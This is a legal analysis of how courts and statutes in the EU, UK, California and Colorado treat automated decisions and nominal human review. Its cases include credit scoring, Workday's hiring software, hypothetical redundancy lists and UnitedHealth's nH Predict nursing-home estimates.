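In the Court's next case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good. She wanted to know how this had happened. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment.

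The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the SCHUFA ruling hadn't settled how much information people could demand. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that on February 27, 2025, the Court held that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that a company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can see which of her data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An agency can no longer withhold an explanation just by citing secrecy, as SCHUFA had done with OQ.

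The Court suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. It didn't require companies to hand over their algorithms, which would be of little use to most applicants. The agency could instead tell the woman with the false debt that her score would have been 93% without it, rather than 84%, so that she would learn both that there was a mistake and how much it mattered.

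But she wouldn't know that the lender's cutoff was 90%. The agency may not know this either, so she would have to ask the lender. If the cutoff were 95%, correcting the debt wouldn't get her the loan. The right to an explanation from the agency therefore closes only part of the gap that worried the Court, because two companies can still each hold part of the reasons for a refusal.

### A hiring tool as the employer's agent

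In the United States, Derek Mobley is trying to hold a software supplier responsible by a different legal route. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruiting software from Workday. He says all of them rejected him. He applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers.

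The federal laws Mobley relies on prohibit discrimination by employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. Mobley's lawyers argue that employers handed Workday part of the work of hiring, so Workday is their agent and is itself liable for any discrimination.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let this theory proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin didn't decide what the software had done. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it found workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. His main remaining claims concern disparate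 impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than merely applying employers' criteria "in a rote way." The rejection emails Mobley received in the middle of the night made it plausible that no person had been involved. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the employer chose the filter and the maker took on no part of the hiring.

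She also described a gap much like the one in SCHUFA. A supplier might secretly design a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sell it to employers who knew nothing about the filter. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the supplier weren't liable either, nobody would be.

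Both courts thus refused to let companies escape a legal duty by dividing a decision between them, but the duties differ. Even an accurate and unbiased credit score needs a legal basis under Article 22 if it settles whether people get loans. Under the laws Mobley relies on, a company may let software reject job applicants without human review, as long as it doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

The agency theory has its own difficulty, because employers can't inspect Workday's models and so hardly seem to control them. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep a right of control even if they seldom use it, since they can reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Chang, who supports holding suppliers liable, would also treat a recommendation that recruiters "almost never override" as equivalent to an automatic rejection.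 This approach resembles the EU Court's test of whether a lender draws strongly on a score, and it would make Workday's liability depend partly on how its customers' recruiters behave.

### Mobley's case in late 2026

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Two months later she extended the claim to people assessed with features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. According to Chang, Workday could exclude a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates. Lin therefore expected Workday to find out how its customers used the product. Genicot doubts that a credit agency can do this in advance.

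Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin let most of the claims under California law proceed in June 2026, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to approve a much larger class action that could cover millions of applicants. She hasn't yet decided whether to approve it, although ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* describes the June ruling as approval of a class action. On November 10, Workday asked her to reject the proposed class and dissolve the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the hearing for March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

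Workday now describes itself to the court as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its lawyers argue that employers turn on and configure the features, and that the employers' recruiters decide whom to reject. One feature compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and a third searches for past applicants who might suit a new opening. Workday says most customers never used the skills comparison, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people.

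If recruiters' habits differ as much as the two lenders' did, this is a serious objection to trying all the claims together. Workday's lawyers could be right about a recruiter who reads every application and wrong about one who opens only the top 20, even if both bought the same ranking. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs respond that Workday used the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that logic disadvantages protected groups.

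According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's lawyers also say that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. Comparing employers with and without the feature is a sensible way to look for its influence, but these outcomes are too broad to show much. If the feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, at least 90% of them would still be rejected or hear nothing at both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need interview rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.

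## How statutes define human involvement in a decision

SCHUFA and Workday both argued that their customers' staff made the decisions. Legislators have tried to settle such arguments in advance by writing into law how much a person must contribute, but their tests differ. A statute may cover a decision because software made it "solely" or "primarily", because nobody had "meaningful" involvement, or because the software "materially influenced" the result, so the same process can meet one test and fail another. Under some laws, a proper human review takes the company outside the rules altogether, while under others it is one of the duties the rules impose.

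### A list of 200 names

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees in Amsterdam, Manchester, Los Angeles and Denver wants to cut 200 jobs. Software scores everyone on performance, attendance and skills, and lists the 200 lowest scorers. A manager looks at each name for about 20 seconds, or 67 minutes in total. He approves 196 of them and replaces the other four with people he picks himself.

British and European lawyers call these dismissals redundancies, because the employer needs fewer workers and isn't accusing anyone of misconduct. The manager is in the loop on Baum and Laux's causal definition because nobody on the list loses a job until he approves, but most of the statutes require him to do more than approve.

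### What "solely" means in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", even though a literal reading of "solely" would exempt any decision in which someone clicks a button. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them doesn't count.

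The redundancy manager clearly has the authority, since he used it four times. He may also be competent, but he can't consider all the relevant data in 20 seconds if an employee's file holds five years of appraisals. A regulator would therefore probably treat the 196 approved dismissals as solely automated. The four people he added lost their jobs in the same exercise, but Article 22 probably doesn't protect them because a person chose them.

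For the 196, the company would need an exception. Consent is a weak basis, because an employee who fears for her job can hardly refuse freely. The contract exception covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract, and it isn't obvious that ending a contract counts as either. In Amsterdam, the company has probably broken the law, and giving the employees an explanation afterward wouldn't change that.

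In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in which companies may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help online lenders, which now have to explain why they couldn't employ loan officers instead. It would do little for a company that automates its redundancy list, because the exception would still cover only entering into or performing a contract. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so disputes over nominal human reviewers would continue.

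### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the "solely" test to dismissals, or something close to them. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that specialists at its office in Kraków, Poland, had examined the alerts before it closed any account. A lower court had accepted that account of events in 2021.

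The appeal judges held that Uber hadn't shown the specialists' involvement to be much more than symbolic, and they noted that nobody had heard the drivers' side first. Uber therefore had to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions. The specialists existed and had a job to do, so the case depended on what Uber could prove about their involvement. A company that claims a person made the decision has to be able to show what that person did. The redundancy manager's employer could produce a log of 200 approvals in 67 minutes, but that would support the employees' case more than the company's.

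On the same day, the court ruled on scores that Ola, another ride-hailing company, gave its working drivers, including one for the likelihood of fraud and another based on earnings. The judges ordered Ola to explain how it used these scores in automated decisions. Article 22 can therefore apply to decisions much less severe than dismissal, such as when a driver keeps his account but gets fewer good rides because of a score.

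For platforms like these, the EU has since gone beyond Article 22. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive doesn't cover redundancies at ordinary employers.

### Britain moves the guidance into the statute

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Under the first, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. European authorities had already set out roughly the same test in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as performance at work. A minister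 may also make regulations specifying that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

The redundancy list also does badly under British law, since it is almost entirely profiling, but the consequences are milder. Companies may now make most automated decisions as long as they tell the person, let her give her views and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she wants it. A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, including health information, so if the attendance score counts sick days, the dismissals in Manchester may be as unlawful as those in Amsterdam. If it doesn't, a dismissed employee in Manchester can demand that a person review the decision, whereas one in Amsterdam had a right not to be dismissed this way at all.

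### California's three conditions for a reviewer

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the regulations, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A decision that a person signed can therefore legally count as made without human involvement if that person doesn't meet all three conditions.

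The conditions don't mention time, although some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency during the public consultation to require that reviewers have enough of it. The agency refused only because it considered the addition unnecessary. In its published replies to comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, it explains that analyzing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". Other commenters wanted a looser rule, under which reviewers would have to be able to analyze results when appropriate but wouldn't have to review each one. The agency rejected that too, though it added that a reviewer needn't look at "all" information.

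Given these replies, the redundancy manager has little to argue. If he had studied 20 files carefully and approved the other 180 with little scrutiny, the 180 would presumably still count as decisions without human involvement. The agency calls its test a "performance-based standard", meaning that a company can't avoid the rules just by declaring that it has a reviewer.

California's rules have final approval, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, the National Law Review reported. A company may let software choose whom to dismiss, but it has to assess the risks, notify employees before it uses the software, explain the result on request, and let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if they can appeal to a qualified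 person who can reverse the decision.

### A law against firing by software alone

California went further on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the full text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't do so or finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person confirmed the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

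The Act defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over "primarily relies". The redundancy manager's employer might argue that he didn't rely solely on the software, because he changed four names. It would struggle to argue that he didn't rely primarily on it, because he started from the software's list and had no time to form a view from anything else. Someone would therefore have to corroborate 196 dismissals, which, in any normal sense of the word, takes more than a 20-second look at a score.

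Proper corroboration may not achieve much either, because the Act lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose the attendance records wrongly show an employee's three months of parental leave as absence. The Act allows the reviewer to check either those records or the employee's personnel file, but only the file would show the leave. A reviewer who checks only the attendance records will find the absences and confirm the score.

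The law probably covers redundancies, although this is not entirely certain. It does not define "termination", and SB 951, another Act of the same session, lists mass layoffs and terminations separately, so an employer could argue that a layoff is not a termination. That argument looks weak, because someone who permanently loses her job has had her employment terminated, and SB 951 amends a different law in which the word has its own history.

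The enforcement section has a more awkward problem. Once it is clear that an employer used an automated system to make "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber lost because it could not meet the same burden. But the rest of the Act refers to disciplinary and termination decisions. "Deactivation", the usual word for closing a gig worker's account, appears to be left over from an earlier draft. The successive summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators deleted the word elsewhere, along with a right for workers to sue for damages. Taken literally, the clause doesn't shift the burden for terminations. A court will probably treat this as a slip, since the same sentence ends by referring to "the disciplinary or termination decision".

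The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of the 196 dismissals counts as one violation, the company owes $98,000, which may be less than it saves by eliminating one job for a year. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue the employer for court orders and punitive damages, which would matter more to a large company.

### Colorado's test of influence

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in decisions about people. It would have applied when an AI system's output was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning that the output assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and the state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce it over the summer (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, and the original never took effect (Morrison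 Foerster, 2026).

Under a new test in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), duties apply when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment, lending, housing or insurance. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law also drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

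The law firm Ogletree Deakins considers this a higher threshold than the old one. It is higher in one respect, because the 2024 test required only that the output could have changed the outcome, while the new one requires that it did affect it. But "more than trivial" is an easier standard to meet than "substantial" sounds. The redundancy list would have met either test, and if ranking people counts as affecting the outcome, nearly every ranking in use will meet the new one.

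Colorado's law differs most from the others in how it treats the reviewer. Careful review doesn't exempt a company from the law, because a manager who spent an hour on each name would still have worked from a ranking. Instead, a dismissed employee can request human review afterward. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". This definition addresses automation bias more directly than the others here, though it will be hard to prove that a reviewer defaulted to the output rather than agreed with it.

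The company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 196 people asked for a review and each took an hour, the reviews would take one person about five weeks. An employer could argue that this is unreasonable, and the argument gets stronger the more people the software has selected.

Colorado's new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a dismissed employee can't sue under it.

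### The AI Act's approach

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its intended purpose and mostly leaves aside whether a person made a particular decision. An annex lists purposes that make a system high-risk, including choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. The supplier and user of a system with a listed purpose have duties however much the user's staff contribute to the decision.

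Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome. It names four kinds of task that can qualify:

- narrow procedural work, such as converting résumés to one format;
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- checking past decisions for unusual patterns, without replacing the human assessment;
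- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing the files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The redundancy software evaluates each employee's performance, which is profiling, so it is high-risk even if the company calls the software's ranking preparatory.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supplier could therefore meet its duty by building a clear screen with an override button, while the company breached its own by assigning an untrained manager to oversee the system.

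None of this requires a person to approve each decision. Baum and Laux point out that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone on the loop who is actually prepared to intervene. A lender that refused loans automatically while a skilled supervisor monitored the system might satisfy Article 14 and still violate Article 22. They also warn that one person may have both roles. The redundancy manager approves names, and the company may also expect him to notice if the software starts treating part-time staff unfairly, but he is poorly placed to do so after working through 200 of its scores. A second person who sampled the results and could suspend the list would do this better.

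An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for the listed purposes to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2, 2028.

### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The company could change its process by giving the manager the employees' full files, 20 minutes per name, and instructions to reach his own view, which would take him almost 67 hours. Or it could remove the scores, so that the software only collected each employee's records and the manager made the choice.

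| Law | 20 seconds a name | 20 minutes a name, with files | Records without scores or ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably automated, and probably unlawful | Probably not solely automated | Not automated |
| UK GDPR | Probably automated, with safeguards | Probably not solely automated | Not automated |
| California privacy rules | Probably automated, with notice and appeal | Human involvement, so outside the rules | Outside the rules |
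| California SB 947 | Needs corroboration that hasn't happened | Allowed, with a notice if the ranking still came first | Probably outside the Act |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered | Outside the Act |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Possibly exempt |

Extra review time changes the answer under the first three laws because they depend on what the reviewer does. It does not affect coverage in Colorado or under the AI Act, where the company would have to change what the software produces. The GDPR entry in the middle column is open to dispute. If the manager studies every file but still follows the ranking almost every time, an employee could use the reasoning in the SCHUFA case to argue that the ranking itself was the decision.

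The last column also has a weakness, because what a tool displays can still influence the manager. Colorado's law partly addresses this, since its exclusion for tools that organize information doesn't cover a ranking or inference that materially influences the decision. But an alphabetical list with some warnings in red might influence the manager as much as a score would.

### Where to set the threshold

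The first argument for a low threshold, one that covers software even when a person has a say, is that a nominal reviewer is cheap. The manager's 67 minutes cost the company perhaps $100 in wages. If that were enough to take 200 dismissals outside the law, few employers would pay for more. The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions as well as technology that replaces them. When the agency narrowed it, some commenters objected that a company could now escape if a person had "even glancing involvement". They argued that businesses had already used this method to avoid New York City's law on hiring algorithms. They also cited research on how readily people follow software, a tendency that experiments on reviewers have measured.

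Employers, by contrast, complained that even the narrowed definition could cover tools they had used for decades. Their examples in the agency's file include software that tracks safety figures or determines who qualifies for a routine bonus. When Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses bill in October 2025, he similarly objected that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments as well as firing, and independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). An employee who got a notice every time software helped set her shifts would soon stop reading them, including any notice about her dismissal.

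Laws usually limit their scope by listing excluded tools, but these lists can create problems. SB 947 excludes calculators and databases outright. California's privacy agency excludes such tools only if they don't replace human decision-making, because it foresaw companies using a calculator's output as the decision. The agency's rule is safer. If a company adds up points for lateness and automatically dismisses anyone with more than ten, the calculation is simple arithmetic, but the employee has no more chance to discuss the decision than if a neural network had made it.

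Critics of a high threshold tend to overlook that it gives companies a reason to pay for careful review, if such review exempts them from the law. Colorado's employers don't have this incentive, since their duties are the same whether the manager spends 20 seconds or an hour on a decision. But the incentive works only if somebody checks. Where regulators rarely ask for logs, a company can get the same benefit by pretending to review decisions carefully.

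This suggests that the legal threshold should depend on the consequence it triggers. A duty to tell people that software played a part is easy to meet, so it can apply broadly. A ban should apply only when no person made a real contribution to the decision, because a broader ban would stop useful work. SB 947 comes close to this. Its ban applies when an employer relies "solely" on software, and its duty to corroborate applies when the employer relies "primarily" on it. However, neither term is defined, so employers and courts can dispute both.

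### When software closes the whole plant

All these laws concern decisions about a particular person. Suppose the company sets aside its list of 200 names and asks a model which of its five plants to close. The model compares energy prices, orders and transport costs, and recommends the Los Angeles plant. The board approves the closure in ten minutes, and 200 people lose their jobs.

The model used no personal data, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply, and neither do their British and Californian equivalents. Colorado's law wouldn't apply at a Denver plant either, because it covers only technology that processes personal data to produce output about an individual. The AI Act lists software intended for decisions about workers' contracts, which doesn't include a model intended for comparing plants. An employee whom the software ranked 199th can demand an explanation under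 several of these laws, but a worker at the closed plant usually can't, even though her job depended just as much on a model's output.

SB 947 might be an exception, perhaps by accident. Its definition of an automated decision system doesn't mention personal data. It covers software whose recommendation assists human judgment and "materially impacts natural persons", as a recommendation to close a plant does. A lawyer for the workers could argue that the closure was also a decision to terminate each of them, and that nobody corroborated it. But the Act's other provisions don't fit this case. They give an employee a description of her own data, and the closure recommendation uses none. They also suggest that the reviewer consult personnel files and witness interviews, which contain nothing about energy prices. A court would probably conclude that the legislature had individual dismissals in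 mind.

Older laws apply to the closure whether a person or software suggested it. In the EU, an employer planning collective redundancies must first consult the workers' representatives. California requires advance notice of mass layoffs, and from January 2027 SB 951 requires some of those notices to include a statement about technology. The statement is compulsory if automation is taking over the workers' jobs, but not if the company only used a model to choose which plant to close.

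## Insurance reviewers measured against an algorithm's estimate

Most statutory tests for human review cover whether the reviewer has the authority, competence and time to change what software proposes, but rarely what happens to her own job if she does. Insurers use NaviHealth, an American company, to review how long they should pay for older patients' nursing-home stays. Its staff could approve a stay that ran past the date estimated by a program called nH Predict, but internal documents show that they had a performance target and that extra days counted against them.

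Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT revealed the target in 2023, in articles that appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, owns NaviHealth and denies that the program decides anyone's coverage. A lawsuit over that question is now before a federal court in Minnesota.

### An estimate of 16.6 days

NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the federal health coverage that Americans get at 65. Traditional Medicare typically allows up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. A private insurer is supposed to cover the same care but can stop paying once it decides the patient no longer needs daily skilled nursing or therapy.

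When a patient arrives, a NaviHealth employee enters the diagnosis and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. nH Predict then finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay and how much therapy they will need, and produces a six-page report with a target discharge date. NaviHealth has published no study of how accurate these estimates are.

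Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The program estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale, and she couldn't dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

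The matching dates don't prove that the estimate caused the denial, since a good estimate would often agree with a doctor's own conclusion. Walter's records contain stronger evidence. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day figure in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

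Even an accurate estimate of this kind is too short for many patients, because it reflects an average. Suppose ten similar patients stayed 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 22, 25 and 33 days. The average is 17 days, but four of them needed longer, and one needed almost twice as long. The average helps a nursing home plan how many beds it needs, but somebody had to examine Walter to find out whether she needed a longer stay than average.

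### Who may approve and who may deny

UnitedHealth says a person always makes the coverage decision. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a staff of about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, and about 122 physician medical directors. A coordinator can approve more days of care but can't deny them. A coordinator who can't establish that a patient still qualifies refers the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's records and decides. (The court papers use the name NaviHealth, which the company changed in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.)

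According to UnitedHealth Group, the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The program helps families and nursing homes prepare for a discharge, for example by arranging care at home. Coordinators also use it to help choose when to review a patient, though they may pick other dates. Walter's case shows that at least one NaviHealth physician had treated the estimate as a reason for a decision. It doesn't refute UnitedHealth's account, because it involved a different insurer and took place before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in May 2020.

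Even on UnitedHealth's account, the estimate can affect coverage through the timing of reviews. A patient whose first serious review comes on day 30 won't lose her coverage on day 17. STAT reports that NaviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the program had projected. If so, the program largely determined when a patient's coverage was reviewed, and a physician then decided whether she still qualified. The two sides disagree about whether that decision also depended on the program.

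In 2021 several coordinators complained that medical directors were overruling them and ending coverage for patients who were plainly still ill. At least two of these patients needed more days of intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company knew nothing of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document.

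The coordinators' power to approve care had limits too. Until November 2023, coordinators who handled advance requests for care couldn't approve rehabilitation for most nursing home residents. They had to send these requests to the physicians, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputed that description and said it had wanted a doctor's expertise in complicated cases. It dropped the rule after what it called a standard review.

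### Within 1% of the estimate

The documents show that in 2022 NaviHealth expected coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. For 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The company applied the target to the combined days of all of a coordinator's patients, so if ten patients had estimates totaling 100 days, their combined stays were supposed to be under 101 days.

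The target therefore didn't forbid any particular extension, but other patients' stays had to be shorter to offset it. If one of the ten needs 20 days instead of 10, the other nine must leave after nine days on average. Some patients leave early anyway because they return to the hospital or prefer to recover at home. The 2023 target counted these short stays, so a coordinator could extend other stays a little more than this example suggests.

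The target could do harm even if the estimates were right on average, because long and short stays wouldn't cancel out exactly. Suppose a coordinator has 400 patients a year with an average estimate of 17 days, or 6,800 days in all, and individual stays typically differ from their estimates by eight days in either direction. If she ignores the target and gives each patient the right number of days, her total will typically differ from the estimated total by about 160 days (8 × √400). The 1% target allows her 68 extra days, so she would exceed it by chance in about one year out of three, compared with one year in ten for the 3% target. To be sure of meeting the 1% target, she would have to move some patients' stays toward the estimate.

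A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors took a closer look when someone missed it. A 1% target is more reasonable for the company as a whole, because chance differences mostly average out across so many patients. But one of the documents listed it among an individual coordinator's goals for the year.

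Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for the length of her patients' stays. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so that goal wasn't the only reason. Other former employees said managers pushed back when they tried to extend care, and asked whether people who repeatedly did so needed retraining. UnitedHealth says it has never rewarded staff for using the program to deny care.

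Under her job description, a coordinator could still approve any stay that met Medicare's criteria. But it isn't always clear whether a stay meets them, and she could follow the estimate in doubtful cases without breaking a rule. One of Lynch's patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, couldn't climb the stairs in his home when his discharge date came. Lynch thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support an extension. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs sitting. The nursing home's head of rehabilitation answered that it wouldn't be safe.

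Property managers who used RealPage's software had to explain in writing each recommendation they rejected, which took time. A NaviHealth coordinator's disagreement with the algorithm could count against her in her evaluation, while a bad denial had much milder consequences for her because a physician had signed it. A training document also supplied replies to nursing homes that thought a patient could not safely leave. Coordinators were to say that the projection came from comparable patients nationwide and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the coordinator can act on a good answer, but the target gave her a reason not to.

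NaviHealth had legitimate reasons to watch how long patients stayed. For decades, some nursing homes kept patients as long as possible and billed Medicare for unnecessary care, and patients at home have a lower risk of infection. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful and objected only to how managers used it. But once a company rewards staff for making stays match the estimate, a close match no longer shows that the estimate was right.

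How often appeals reversed a coordinator's cases would have been a better measure, since the people judging those appeals didn't work for NaviHealth. The company did track appeals, and Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. Lawmakers can also protect reviewers directly. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers gig work, protects the people who oversee a platform's software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job.

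### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, his family says UnitedHealth stopped paying two and a half weeks after he began physical therapy, although a therapist's notes described paralyzed and weak muscles. He stayed in the nursing home until he died about a year later, at a cost of about $150,000. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, and more patients have since joined.

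The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* repeats it, along with the plaintiffs' claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that the patients won, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* explains. Out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Those 20 cases are weak evidence about the other 9,980, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some of the sickest can't manage it. The figure also measures the company's denials, not the program's estimates, and the program might have estimated a patient's stay correctly even where the denial was wrong, or the reverse.

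On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes his explanation that the court "need only review insurance documents" to resolve them. In those documents, UnitedHealthcare promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The surviving claims depend on who made the decisions, so the court can rule on them without determining whether Lokken needed more therapy.

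The plaintiffs argue in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they were promised. On this theory, a member could have lost something of value even if a physician who ignored the program would have made the same decision.

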